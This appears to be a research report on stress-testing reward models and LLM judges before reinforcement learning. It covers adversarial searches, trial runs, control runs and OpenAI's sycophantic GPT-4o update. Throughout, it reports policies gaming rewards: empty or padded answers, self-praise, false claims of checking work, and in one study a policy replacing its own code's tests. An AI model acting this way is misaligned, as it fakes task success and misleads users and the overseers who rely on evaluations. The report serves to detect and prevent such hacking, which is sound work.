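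The Evaluator Stress Test, described by Shihab, Akter and Sharma in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2026), uses edits to detect gaming in a policy's outputs. It separates the part of a score that depends on features such as formatting from the part that depends on content. On language tasks, it found 78.6% of gaming cases (recall), and 74.2% of its alarms were correct (precision). It therefore raised about 27 false alarms for every 100 cases of gaming.

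The precision would be lower where gaming is rarer. If half of the tested outputs were gamed, the two figures imply that the test also flags 27% of honest outputs. In a run where only 5% of outputs are gamed, about 87% of the outputs it flags would then be honest. The test examines what a policy has already learned to do, so it can help researchers interpret a trial run but can't replace one.

### Selecting the best of many outputs

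Best-of-*n* needs the least compute of the tests that use the reward model's scores to select which outputs researchers examine. Researchers can sample a large set of outputs once and reuse it for every reward model and every smaller value of *n*.

How far this selection moves from the starting policy follows from *n* alone. Let *u* be an output's position in the starting policy's distribution of scores, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Selection multiplies the output's probability by *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, because the other *n* − 1 outputs all have to score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives the formula that Gao and colleagues used:

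$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula is exact if no two outputs have the same score and is otherwise an upper bound. For *n* = 16, it gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.83 nats. Each further nat requires almost three times as many outputs, so imitating a long training run by selection takes a lot of compute.

The factor also never exceeds *n*, which limits what the test can find. If the starting policy produces an overrated output once in a million attempts, best-of-16 selects it at most 16 times in a million. Selecting it half the time would require about 693,000 outputs per prompt.

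Best-of-n always draws from the starting policy, so it can miss outputs that training would reach in stages. If quality already falls at a moderate *n*, the reward model has errors that training can easily reach. If quality doesn't fall, there may still be errors in outputs further from the starting policy.

Good performance in best-of-n does not reliably predict good performance in training either, as the Llama-based reward models of Malik and colleagues showed.

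### Searching for overrated outputs

A program can also search for outputs that the reward model overrates but the starting policy would rarely write, as Tiwari and colleagues did with their string search. However, such a search can find meaningless strings that an ordinary policy might never produce.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) restricted the search to short texts to which the judge's own language model assigned high probability, and tested whether LLM judges would accept them as correct answers to questions with known solutions. In 22 of the 24 combinations of six judges and four datasets, the judge accepted at least one text for more than 90% of the questions. This is a lenient measure, because only one of up to several hundred texts had to work. At the median, a single text worked 30% of the time. With most judges, the texts were much less effective when added to a wrong solution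 than when they replaced it.

They then used GRPO to train a small policy against Qwen3-30B, one of the most vulnerable judges. On MATH, the policy learned to exploit the original judge in five of ten runs, but in none of ten after they retrained the judge on the search's findings. The search therefore produced useful training examples, but it was less successful at predicting which exploits a policy would learn. Across the runs on MATH and GSM8K, 88% of the wrong answers that the original judge accepted were empty, an exploit the search had not found.

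The search results also did not predict which other judges policies would exploit. One judge accepted the texts for fewer than 4% of questions in every dataset, yet policies exploited it in all five runs. Another accepted them for almost all questions in three of the four datasets, but the policy trained against it did not learn the trick. For these two judges, Li and colleagues had reused texts from searches on other models, so searching each judge separately might have given a more accurate estimate. The policy had only 0.5 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have found the second judge's weakness.

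### A policy trained to find errors

The most adaptive test uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary, a policy rewarded for finding the reward model's errors. An error is an output with a high score and low quality, but measuring quality directly would require a reference measure during training. Bukharin and colleagues use disagreement with a second reward model instead. If *R*<sub>1</sub> is the score from the reward model under test, *R*<sub>2</sub> the score from the second one and *T*(*x*) the average *R*<sub>1</sub> of the starting policy's answers to prompt *x*, the adversary's reward is

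$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*C* is a constant large enough to make the second case always worse. The adversary must therefore keep the target's score above average while lowering the second reward model's score as far as possible. The researchers tried 8, 10 and 12 for λ, which makes a low score from the second model matter far more than a very high score from the target. Rewarding disagreement alone would also favour good answers that both models rate highly but to different degrees.

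With invented scores, a threshold of 0.2 and λ = 10, the adversary and an ordinary policy prefer different answers:

| Answer | Score from the target | Score from the second model | Ordinary policy's reward | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | −10.5 |
| Nonsense that only the target overrates | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.5 | 20.5 |
| Padded answer that both overrate | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | −16.0 |

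The ordinary policy learns to write the padded answer, while the adversary learns to write nonsense. So an adversary can expose an error that the ordinary policy would never reach in training, yet miss the error that the ordinary policy would exploit. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss answers that all the reward models overrate.

Disagreement between the two models is a useful sign of low quality only when it is extreme. In a simulation with a gold reward model, its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for the adversary's. The researchers therefore kept only answers on which the two models disagreed much more than on the starting policy's answers.

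They attacked three leading public reward models and compared the adversary with an ordinary policy trained for three times as long as was best for its quality. Human annotators judged 50 pairs of answers per method, and an attack counted as a success if the reward model gave the higher score to the answer they considered worse.

| Reward model under attack | Adversary | Ordinary policy, trained too long | Replacing words with synonyms |
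|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 18% |

The adversary found a different weakness in each model. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. In the simulation, the ordinary policy often still wrote good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

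The adversary's success rates therefore provide little evidence about how soon an ordinary policy would go wrong. The ordinary policies' rates, between 18% and 24%, are too close together to show whether the reward model that was easiest to attack was also the easiest to hack.

The repair experiment is better evidence that the errors matter in training. The researchers added about 1,000 pairs to the reward model's training data, each marking an ordinary answer as better than one of the adversary's, and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Ordinary policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a conventional one. In the simulation, their best gold score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that the score started to fall later.

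Adding random answers from other prompts to the training data also helped, but less, which suggests that some of the benefit came from the specific errors the adversary had found. The repair mostly delayed reward hacking, so other errors must remain. The repaired reward models were all built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the experiment can't show that a high attack rate predicts early hacking across different reward models.

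Training an adversary took 192 GPU-hours, the same as training an ordinary policy, so it saves no computing time over a trial run. Two rounds of repair raised the total computing time for training the reward model and final policy from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. The adversary gives developers a large set of errors they can use as training data, whereas an ordinary trial run shows which errors a policy exploits when trained only to increase its score.

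## What developers report from their own training runs

Most of these studies used small policies trained for research on reward models. Companies train much larger policies for their products. Two of them, OpenAI and the information company Thomson Reuters, have described in some detail how they choose and check their rewards. Neither describes requiring a reward model to train a trial policy successfully before adopting it, though either may run such trials without publishing them. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did something similar in 2022, when they trained a policy on one reward model and scored it with another built from separate data, but as an experiment rather than a requirement for using a reward model.

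### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains model updates on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the model's data and its memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so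 the new signal probably favoured such answers.

Two changes can each look harmless and still do damage together. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one. The user ratings, at their chosen weight, favor the flattering answer by 0.8 points, and a second change favors it by 0.3. These figures are invented because OpenAI does not state its weights. The last column uses the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with β = 0.1.

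| Reward | Lead of the flattering answer | Its odds against the honest answer, compared with before training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal alone | −1.0 | 0.00005 times |
| With the second change | −0.7 | 0.0009 times |
| With user ratings | −0.2 | 0.14 times |
| With both | +0.1 | 2.7 times |

The reward still reduces flattery after either change alone but increases it after both, so a developer who tests the changes separately will approve both.

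OpenAI writes that it often tests many minor adjustments to training independently before combining them in one model. Testing an adjustment normally requires training something with it, so OpenAI probably ran trials of some kind. It does not say how long these runs were, whether any tested a reward signal, or which measure decided the result.

### What the checks before release showed

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process did not test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released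 the update.

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same evidence. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the results it checks in these tests, so a policy trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on that measure. A policy does well with a second judge that shares the first one's bias for the same reason.

The updated model was a policy trained on the new mixture of rewards, so OpenAI had already done the training that a stress test requires, at full scale. A smaller trial run would probably have passed too if the company had judged it by the same measurements. It could still have been useful because it would have come earlier, when the reward weights were easier to change. OpenAI could also have trained one policy with the user ratings and one without them to learn how much the ratings contributed.

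The company had no measure of sycophancy. A simple one asks the policy each question twice, once neutrally and once after the user has stated a mistaken belief, and counts how often the policy changes its answer to agree with the user. About 200 questions per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, and would take very little compute compared with training.

Such a test would still have missed part of the problem, because encouraging someone to act on impulse is not a factual error. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse, and a trial policy that only answers isolated prompts has no memory of the user. The failure would not have been obvious to a casual reader either, because a sycophantic model still writes complete, fluent answers. When the policy in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* collapsed, by contrast, its responses shrank to a few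 words. The expert testers did notice something, but they had no name for it.

### What OpenAI changed

After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It planned an optional early testing phase for volunteers and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also said it would refine its core training techniques. Nearly all the measures in the longer account apply to the finished model, and none requires a reward signal to pass a test before training.

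In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it carried out smaller-scale training and evaluations. The aims, as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, included assessing the model's behaviour and gathering more evidence of alignment before going ahead with the large run. This follows the reasoning of a stress test, but OpenAI was testing a model and its safeguards, not a reward model.

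A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposal says developers should avoid reinforcing reward hacks, check training data both with AI agents and by hand, and tune graders to penalise models that exploit the test environment. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because training could otherwise teach the model to make that reasoning look acceptable, and people who read it to catch misbehaviour would lose their evidence. OpenAI expects to revise these early guidelines, and they don't show what it already does.

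Penalising known exploits can make the remaining hacking harder to detect. In its research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, the UK government's AI Security Institute warns that developers who fix hackable training environments one after another will probably leave the hacks that are harder to catch. Suppose a reward has ten exploits and reviewers can recognise seven. Once developers fix those seven, the policy can only learn the three that reviewers can't recognise, so the next run looks clean even if the policy hacks just as much. The institute would like to see theoretical models of this process. It also suggests an exercise in which researchers try to detect problems in a reward model that others have deliberately made faulty.

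### Thomson's check for noisy judges

Thomson Reuters documents a check on rewards before training, though it takes far fewer resources than a trial run. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, August 2026) describes two language models that the company adapted from openly available Qwen models for work in law, tax and journalism. About two thirds of the rewards used to train them come from LLM judges, since no program can decide whether a contract is well drafted.

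Chen and colleagues regard agreement with subject-matter experts as the basis of a valid reward. But experts can't review a judge again after every change to its prompt, rubric, underlying model or settings. The team therefore checks whether each new version can tell answers apart consistently, which is easier to measure.

An LLM judge may give the same answer different scores on different occasions. To measure this, the researchers take a fixed set of prompts with several answers each and have the judge score every answer several times. The variance among repeated scores for one answer is the judge's noise, σ²<sub>judge</sub>. When the judge scores each answer only once, as in training, the variance across answers to the same prompt, σ²<sub>adv</sub>, contains this noise plus any stable differences between the answers. Subtracting the noise gives the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

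$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{adv}} - \sigma^2_{\mathrm{judge}}}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{judge}}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{adv}}}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{judge}}} - 1.$$

Three invented judges show what the ratio picks up:

| Judge | Variance across answers | Variance on rescoring | SNR | Share of the variance that is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers better answers, consistently | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2 | 80% |
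| Prefers better answers, erratically | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Prefers longer answers, consistently | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2 | 80% |

All three judges spread their scores equally widely, so Razin and colleagues' reward variance would not distinguish them. The ratio does identify the second judge, whose scores are mostly noise. Chen and colleagues use the ratio to reject such judges and do not try to maximize it.

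The third judge passes, although length may be unrelated to quality. Chen and colleagues state that the ratio averages zero for a judge whose scores are independent of quality, but this is true only if the scores are also independent of every other feature of the answer. The answers are also fixed, so the check has the same limits as any static evaluation.

The researchers found the ratio imperfect but useful for predicting whether a reward would later rise during reinforcement learning. It predicts the proxy reward rather than quality, and the third judge in the table would probably do very well by this standard. Chen and colleagues write that the check does not establish agreement with experts or replace later validation by experts and in training. They do not describe that later validation in their account of the rewards, so it is unclear what training result would lead them to drop a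 reward.

### Rewards built to resist known tricks

Chen and colleagues also design their rewards to discourage foreseeable tricks. For several tasks, a judge scores four to six criteria from 1 to 7, and the reward uses their geometric mean. An answer that scores 7, 7, 7 and 1 gets 4.3 instead of the ordinary average of 5.5, so fluent writing makes up for bad advice less easily. Another reward measures the variety of sources. A report that cites a single source twice gets 0.71 instead of 1, which discourages padding with one convenient reference.

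Such protections matter here because the training used no KL penalty. During the first stage of reinforcement learning for the smaller model, the share of claims that the cited sources supported rose from 47% to 65%, and the share without a citation fell from 13% to about 1%. The scoring discouraged attaching sources at random, since a claim with an irrelevant source earned 0.05 points and a claim with no source earned 0.1. These improvements are encouraging, but the judges that classified the claims also supplied the reward.

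A separate comparison scored a model before and after training in the research system that Thomson Reuters uses in production. The trained model did better on five of six qualities, with the largest gains in factuality and completeness. This is better evidence because it tests the model outside the simplified environment in which it was trained. However, the comparison measures only the combined effect of all the rewards, so a harmful reward could go unnoticed if the others outweighed it.

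### Trial runs for data

The Thomson team did use trial training to choose the mixture of preference data for DPO. They trained a smaller model on many mixtures, measured each result on a range of tasks, and used a statistical model to decide which mixtures to try next and at what size. They then refined the choice on the large model. The best mixture achieved a combined score of 0.70, compared with 0.20 for a mixture chosen by hand.

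The mixture that worked best on the smaller model did not work best on the large one. Chen and colleagues report that, without the further search, it would have done worse on the large model than the mixture chosen by hand. This project compared data mixtures rather than reward models, and used DPO rather than reinforcement learning. But it is a real development project in which small trial runs led to the wrong choice for a larger model, as the theory on starting policies suggests can happen with rewards.

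The GPU-hours reported in the same paper help estimate how much compute trial runs for rewards would need. Reinforcement learning for the large model, including the judges, took about 50,500 of 87,842 GPU-hours, and its first stage took 15,360. The 192 GPU-hours that Bukharin and colleagues spent on one policy would be about 1% of that stage, although hours on different processors are not strictly comparable. Separate trials for two dozen rewards would take about 30%, and they would miss interactions like the one OpenAI suspects in GPT-4o. One trial of the final mixture would take much less compute. Compute use is therefore a weak reason to skip trial runs entirely, though it is a good reason not to repeat one after every edit to a judge's prompt.

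### Which failures become public

The GPT-4o case shows that a faulty mixture of rewards can get through a large company's checks and reach the public. The failure was hard to keep quiet because, according to OpenAI, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year, but the failure rate can't be calculated from one well-known withdrawal, since milder failures may have gone unnoticed and a company that abandons a reward after a bad internal run does not have to disclose it. Successful stress tests would be especially hard to see from outside, because the faulty model is never released.

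Outside reviewers can check the accounts that developers do publish. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed an OpenAI report on training runs in which graders had accidentally scored the models' reasoning, and mostly agreed with the company's analysis. Such a review makes one published case more trustworthy, but researchers would need records of all large training runs, including those in which nothing went wrong, to estimate how often reward models fail in them.

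## Designing and reading a stress test

The accounts from OpenAI and Thomson Reuters don't describe a procedure for testing a reward by training a trial policy on it, so a developer has to assemble one from research studies. Many of those studies lacked something needed to make a decision about a reward model, such as repeated runs or a control run.

### A protocol in ten steps

1. Write down the planned use and the conditions for failure. The plan should name the target policy, the training method, the number of steps and the expected KL divergence. A developer might decide that the reward model fails if the reference measure drops more than five points below its peak in any run. A rule made after the run is too easy to bend around a bad curve.
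2. Choose a trial policy from the target's model family that already succeeds at the task some of the time. A related policy is more likely to write the kinds of answers that the target will write, and so to find the same errors.
3. Choose prompts of middling difficulty from the planned training set, so that most prompts get both right and wrong answers for GRPO to compare. With eight answers per prompt, a policy that succeeds 30% of the time gets such a mixture on 94% of prompts, compared with 8% if it succeeds 1% of the time.
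4. Freeze the reward model together with its instructions, its rubric and the rule for combining step scores. In the run by Tiwari and colleagues, the rule of taking the lowest step score made an empty opening sentence profitable.
5. Use the algorithm planned for the real run, because a reward model that works for best-of-n can fail with PPO.
6. Use the planned KL penalty, and add one run with a much weaker penalty. The planned penalty gives the best forecast of the real run. The weaker one shows whether the reward model is sound or the penalty is merely keeping the policy away from its errors.
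7. Train for the planned number of steps, then for about half as long again. The extra steps show how much margin there is, and developers should judge them separately.
8. Choose a reference measure that shares as little as possible with the reward model, and apply it to held-out prompts. Wahi points out that new prompts and a new judge catch different problems. New prompts can reveal that the policy has memorised cases, but if the same judge grades them, a trick that fools this judge everywhere will go unnoticed. Developers also need a second held-out set that they use only once, at the end, because they will have used the first to choose checkpoints.
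9. Run a control with the same policy, prompts and settings, but use the reference measure as the reward. The control shows how much the policy could have learned. If the reference measure is too expensive for a full run, a shorter control is better than none.
10. Repeat the test with at least three random seeds and report each run separately.

An average over seeds can be a result that no single run produced. *Steering RL Training* tested ways to stop a small language model from cheating on programming problems, with three runs for each method. Most runs ended with either almost no cheating or cheating in 40–60% of answers. One method averaged 15%, but only one of its three runs had learned to cheat, presumably in about 45% of answers.

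### What a control run reveals

Comparing a trained policy only with its starting point can hide damage. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives an example from its testbed, CHERRL. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, once with only an LLM judge's score as the reward (the control) and four times with an added bonus of 0.5 for answers with a particular feature. In one of the bonus runs, the feature was a certain format, and the policy never learned to exploit it. The table compares the control and the other three policies with the starting model on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

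| Reward | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 42.8 |
| Judge alone (control) | 47.4 |
| Judge plus a bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Judge plus a bonus for blessings | 43.2 |
| Judge plus a bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

The three policies in the bottom rows all learned to exploit their bonus, yet two of them scored higher than before training. Without a control, these two would have looked like improvements. The control shows that the same training could have raised their scores by another 3.0 and 4.2 points.

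A control can also keep testers from blaming planted biases for a drop in performance they didn't cause. When the researchers trained the policy on instruction-following tasks instead, its score on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark, fell from 10.3 to 8.5 even without a bonus, so the planted biases can't explain that drop.

In *Steering RL Training*, a loophole let the policy replace the tests of its own code, and a control run was trained without it. Before training, the policy cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of answers. After training with the loophole, it cheated in 79%, while the control stayed near zero. This ties the cheating to the loophole rather than to reinforcement learning in general.

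If the reference measure is an LLM judge, the control policy may learn to exploit that judge, so developers need to read the control's outputs too.

### How capable the trial policy should be

The concern that a weak trial policy may not expose a reward's flaws goes back at least to *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022). They trained agents of varying capability on flawed handwritten rewards in four simulated environments. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward, and the change was sometimes abrupt. In the traffic simulation, for example, when agents were rewarded for high average speed, only those with larger networks learned to block the motorway on-ramp, so this reward would have passed a test that used only small networks.

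Recent evidence from language models on the effect of policy size is mixed. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher scores from the reference panel, but the share of newly accepted criteria that the panel rejected grew about as fast as it had with 7 billion parameters. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that hacking did not appear below a certain model size in its environment. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three different families ended up hacking at similar rates, between 45% and 50%.

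By contrast, *SpecBench* (2026) found signs of less hacking in more capable coding models. Weak and strong models alike passed nearly all the tests they could see, but the strong ones did much better on hidden tests. Even the strongest models did worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. *SpecBench* tested finished models, so its results don't show what each would have learned from training on the visible tests.

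Models of the same size can also differ widely in how often they exploit shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models built on the same 671-billion-parameter base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from example answers after its initial training, exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained from the base with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models differ in all of their training after the base.

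These results may arise because a more capable policy can use more exploits but can also succeed honestly more easily. If so, neither a small nor a large trial policy is always the stricter test. A developer with enough resources should test two sizes and treat disagreement between the results as a reason to test a policy closer to the target one.

The trial policy must also be able to produce the exploit. The CHERRL researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature their biased judges rewarded. It produced the required words, blessings or self-praise in at least 95% of attempts, but a strict output format in only 66%. The policy was also much slower to adopt the format in training. Developers can run the same check in minutes by prompting a trial policy for exploits they already know. If it can't produce them on request, its failure to discover them in training is little evidence that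 the reward model resists them.

Some evidence suggests that testing with a smaller policy can rank reward models in the same order as testing with a larger one. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, used PPO to train four policies on each of seven reward models and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks. The order of the seven reward models was the same for Qwen2.5-7B as for Qwen2.5-32B. For two policies from other families, the top four kept that order, but the bottom three changed places. These are scores after training, so they don't show whether overoptimization would begin at the same point in a small policy and a large one.

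### What to measure and report

The main result of a stress test is a pair of curves, one for the average proxy reward and one for the reference measure, both on held-out prompts. Wahi also defines a signed gap, the proxy reward minus the true reward. With *P<sub>t</sub>* for the average proxy reward at step *t* and *Q<sub>t</sub>* for the reference measure, the gap and its change since the start are

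$$g_t = P_t - Q_t, \qquad g_t - g_0 = (P_t - P_0) - (Q_t - Q_0).$$

The change in the gap is more informative than the gap itself because a reward model may overrate every answer equally from the start, which does no harm in training. Both figures require the two measures to use the same scale, and Wahi warns against comparing gaps from unrelated benchmarks without calibration. Subtracting the starting gap removes any constant added to all the proxy scores, but it doesn't correct for a difference in scale, because a reward model with scores twice as large would still show twice the rise.

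One way to calibrate is to translate proxy scores into the units of the reference measure. Before training, developers score a few thousand of the starting policy's answers with both measures and fit a straight line, *a* + *bP*, that predicts the reference score from the proxy score. The calibrated gap at step *t* is

$$c_t = (a + bP_t) - Q_t.$$

The gap is zero at the start and grows when answers are worse than their proxy scores would have implied before training. Late in a run, scores may be far above any used to fit the line, so the size of a large gap is only a rough estimate. The gap can also widen while quality rises, so Wahi insists on reporting both curves as well.

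Developers should also report the step and the KL divergence at which the reference measure peaks. The step is useful for planning a run with the same settings, and the KL divergence helps to compare runs that learn at different speeds. A flat reference curve is also worth reporting, because the reward can stop measuring the task without performance getting worse. In a case Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised a system's pass rate under an LLM judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the judge's vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

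Readers can't tell from scores alone what the policy has learned, so the report should also include answers from several checkpoints that score high on the proxy and low on the reference measure, with a count of how often each kind of failure occurs. Comparing early answers with late ones makes it easier to see how the policy exploits the proxy. In the CHERRL runs, an AI agent that compared checkpoints detected the hacking in all six runs where it occurred and dated its start to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined one step at a time missed it in three of the six.

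Stress test results also need margins of error, which researchers often leave out. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer plans to train a policy on mathematics for 500 steps. The reference measure is accuracy on 500 held-out problems, graded with an answer key. Before the test, the developer decides that the reward model fails if accuracy falls more than five percentage points below its peak in any of three seeds. The line fitted to the starting policy's answers is accuracy = 30 + 10*P*, where *P* is the proxy reward, so each extra point of proxy reward goes with ten more percentage points of accuracy.

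| Step | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Calibrated gap | Accuracy of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 40% | 40% | 0 | 40% |
| 100 | 2 | 1.6 | 46% | 46% | 0 | 45% |
| 200 | 5 | 2.1 | 51% | 50% | 1 | 49% |
| 300 | 9 | 2.5 | 55% | 52% | 3 | 52% |
| 400 | 15 | 2.9 | 59% | 49% | 10 | 54% |
| 500 | 24 | 3.3 | 63% | 43% | 20 | 55% |

Accuracy peaks at step 300, at 9 nats, and then falls by nine points while the proxy reward continues to rise. Because the peak is the best of six noisy measurements, it looks slightly too high. The developer therefore tests the checkpoints from steps 300 and 500 on the second set of 500 problems, and finds accuracies of 51% and 43%. The margin of error for this eight-point difference is about six points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. In the other two seeds, accuracy also peaks before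 step 400 and then drops by seven points.

The control reaches 55% with the same settings, which rules out two other explanations, that the problems are too hard for the policy or that the algorithm is unstable. The developer then reads the 50 highest-scoring wrong answers from step 500. Of these, 31 end by claiming to have checked the result, compared with 4 of 50 at the start. The reward model fails the test for a 500-step run, and the developer knows which error to fix first.

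If the planned run were only 200 steps, the developer could use the same results to approve the reward model for that length and that type of policy. By step 200, the policy has gained ten points, about as much as the control, and the calibrated gap is one point.

Approving the 500-step run on the condition that it stops at step 300 would be riskier, because the larger policy may peak earlier. The developer would have to monitor the reference measure during the real run, since stopping by the proxy reward alone does not work. In the three runs by Mahmoud and colleagues with policies of different sizes, the proxy reward was highest at the end of training, where the panel's score was between 0.45% and 1.81% lower than at the best checkpoint.

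### How a flawed reward model can pass

A trial run can only reveal errors that the policy encounters. If it samples 256 answers at each of 1,000 steps, the reward model scores 256,000 answers. A flaw with a probability of one in a million has this chance of appearing at least once:

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{256{,}000} \approx 23\%.$$

The trial would need about three million answers to have a 95% chance of encountering the flaw. If the real run samples ten million, it will almost certainly encounter a flaw that the trial had a 77% chance of missing. The calculation assumes that the policy does not drift towards the flaw. Training may first make similar answers more common, which would make the flaw appear sooner. But the policy may not learn the flaw from a single appearance.

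The CHERRL runs show how much the length of a trial matters. The researchers planted one bias in each of eight runs and recorded the step at which the policy began to exploit it.

| Length of trial | Biases exploited by then |
|---|---|
| 100 steps | 2 of 8 |
| 200 steps | 3 of 8 |
| 400 steps | 4 of 8 |
| 500 steps | 6 of 8 |

In the other two runs, the policy never exploited the bias, perhaps because it too rarely produced the rewarded feature. All eight reward models were flawed by design, so these two runs were false passes. The biases that the policy took longest to discover were also the most harmful. It discovered the bonus for self-praise only after 460 steps on medical questions and 478 on instruction-following, and its scores on the matching benchmarks were 11.3 and 9.6 points below the controls. The four biases it discovered earlier lowered scores by 3.0 to 6.0 points. Six cases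 are too few to establish a rule, but a short trial would have missed the two most harmful biases here.

A reward model can also pass because of lucky random seeds. If *n* independent runs show no failure, the failure rate per run could still be as high as 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> at 95% confidence.

| Clean runs | Failure rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | up to 95% |
| 3 | up to 63% |
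| 5 | up to 45% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 59 | up to 5% |

Three clean runs are weak evidence that a reward model is safe, but one failed run with a confirmed exploit is enough to show that it has a serious error. If a third of runs go wrong, as in one condition in *Steering RL Training*, all three runs would be clean about 30% of the time. More seeds do not help if the reference measure shares the reward model's error, because every run then looks equally good.

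### How a usable reward model can fail

Training far beyond the planned length is the easiest way to get a false alarm. Most imperfect reward models will break under enough optimization, so a collapse at step 2,000 is weak evidence that a 200-step run will fail. The protocol therefore separates the planned steps from the extra ones. A collapse soon after the planned end is still a warning, since a different policy or a higher learning rate could make it happen earlier.

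An unstable training algorithm can ruin a policy whatever the reward. Singh and colleagues saw accuracy collapse during training even though the reward was based on correct answers. If performance also falls in the control run, the developer should change the learning rate, batch size or another setting and repeat the test before blaming the reward model.

If the task is too hard, the reference curve and the control both stay flat, and the test can't show whether a policy can learn the task from the reward model.

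| Trial run | Control run | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Reference measure rises and stays up | Rises | Pass for this policy and length |
| Rises, then falls | Rises | Overoptimization of the reward model |
| Stays flat | Rises | The reward model does not teach the task |
| Stays flat | Stays flat | Task too hard, or training too short |
| Falls | Falls | Unstable training, or a faulty reference measure |

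Before rejecting a reward model, someone should also read answers from before and after the peak to confirm that the later ones are actually worse, because the reference measure may be penalising a harmless change of format.

### What a stress test costs

Dou and colleagues trained policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters using PPO, and each run took 32 H800 GPUs about 48 hours, or 1,536 GPU-hours. At that rate, testing five reward models with three seeds each would take 15 runs and 23,040 GPU-hours. Three control runs, shared by all five reward models, would add 4,608 GPU-hours.

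| Training run | GPU-hours per run | Five reward models, three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with 4 billion parameters, 200 steps (*Steering RL Training*) | 12 | 180 |
| Policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Dou and colleagues) | 1,536 | 23,040 |
| Policy with 32 billion parameters (Dou and colleagues) | 4,608 | 69,120 |

The runs that used the least compute trained only a small set of added parameters and took their reward from program tests, which need much less compute than a reward model. Dou and colleagues trained on 1.25 million prompts. Training on a tenth as many would have taken roughly a tenth of the time, but with a greater risk of stopping before a failure appeared.

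How much stress testing adds to the total computation depends on how much was used to train the reward model. Dou and colleagues used about 159,600 GPU-hours for the initial training of their larger reward model, so three test runs would add 3%. The final stage of its training, on human rankings, took only about eight GPU-hours. For a developer who builds a reward model through that stage alone, each PPO run would take 192 times as much computation as training the reward model.

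### Cheap tests first

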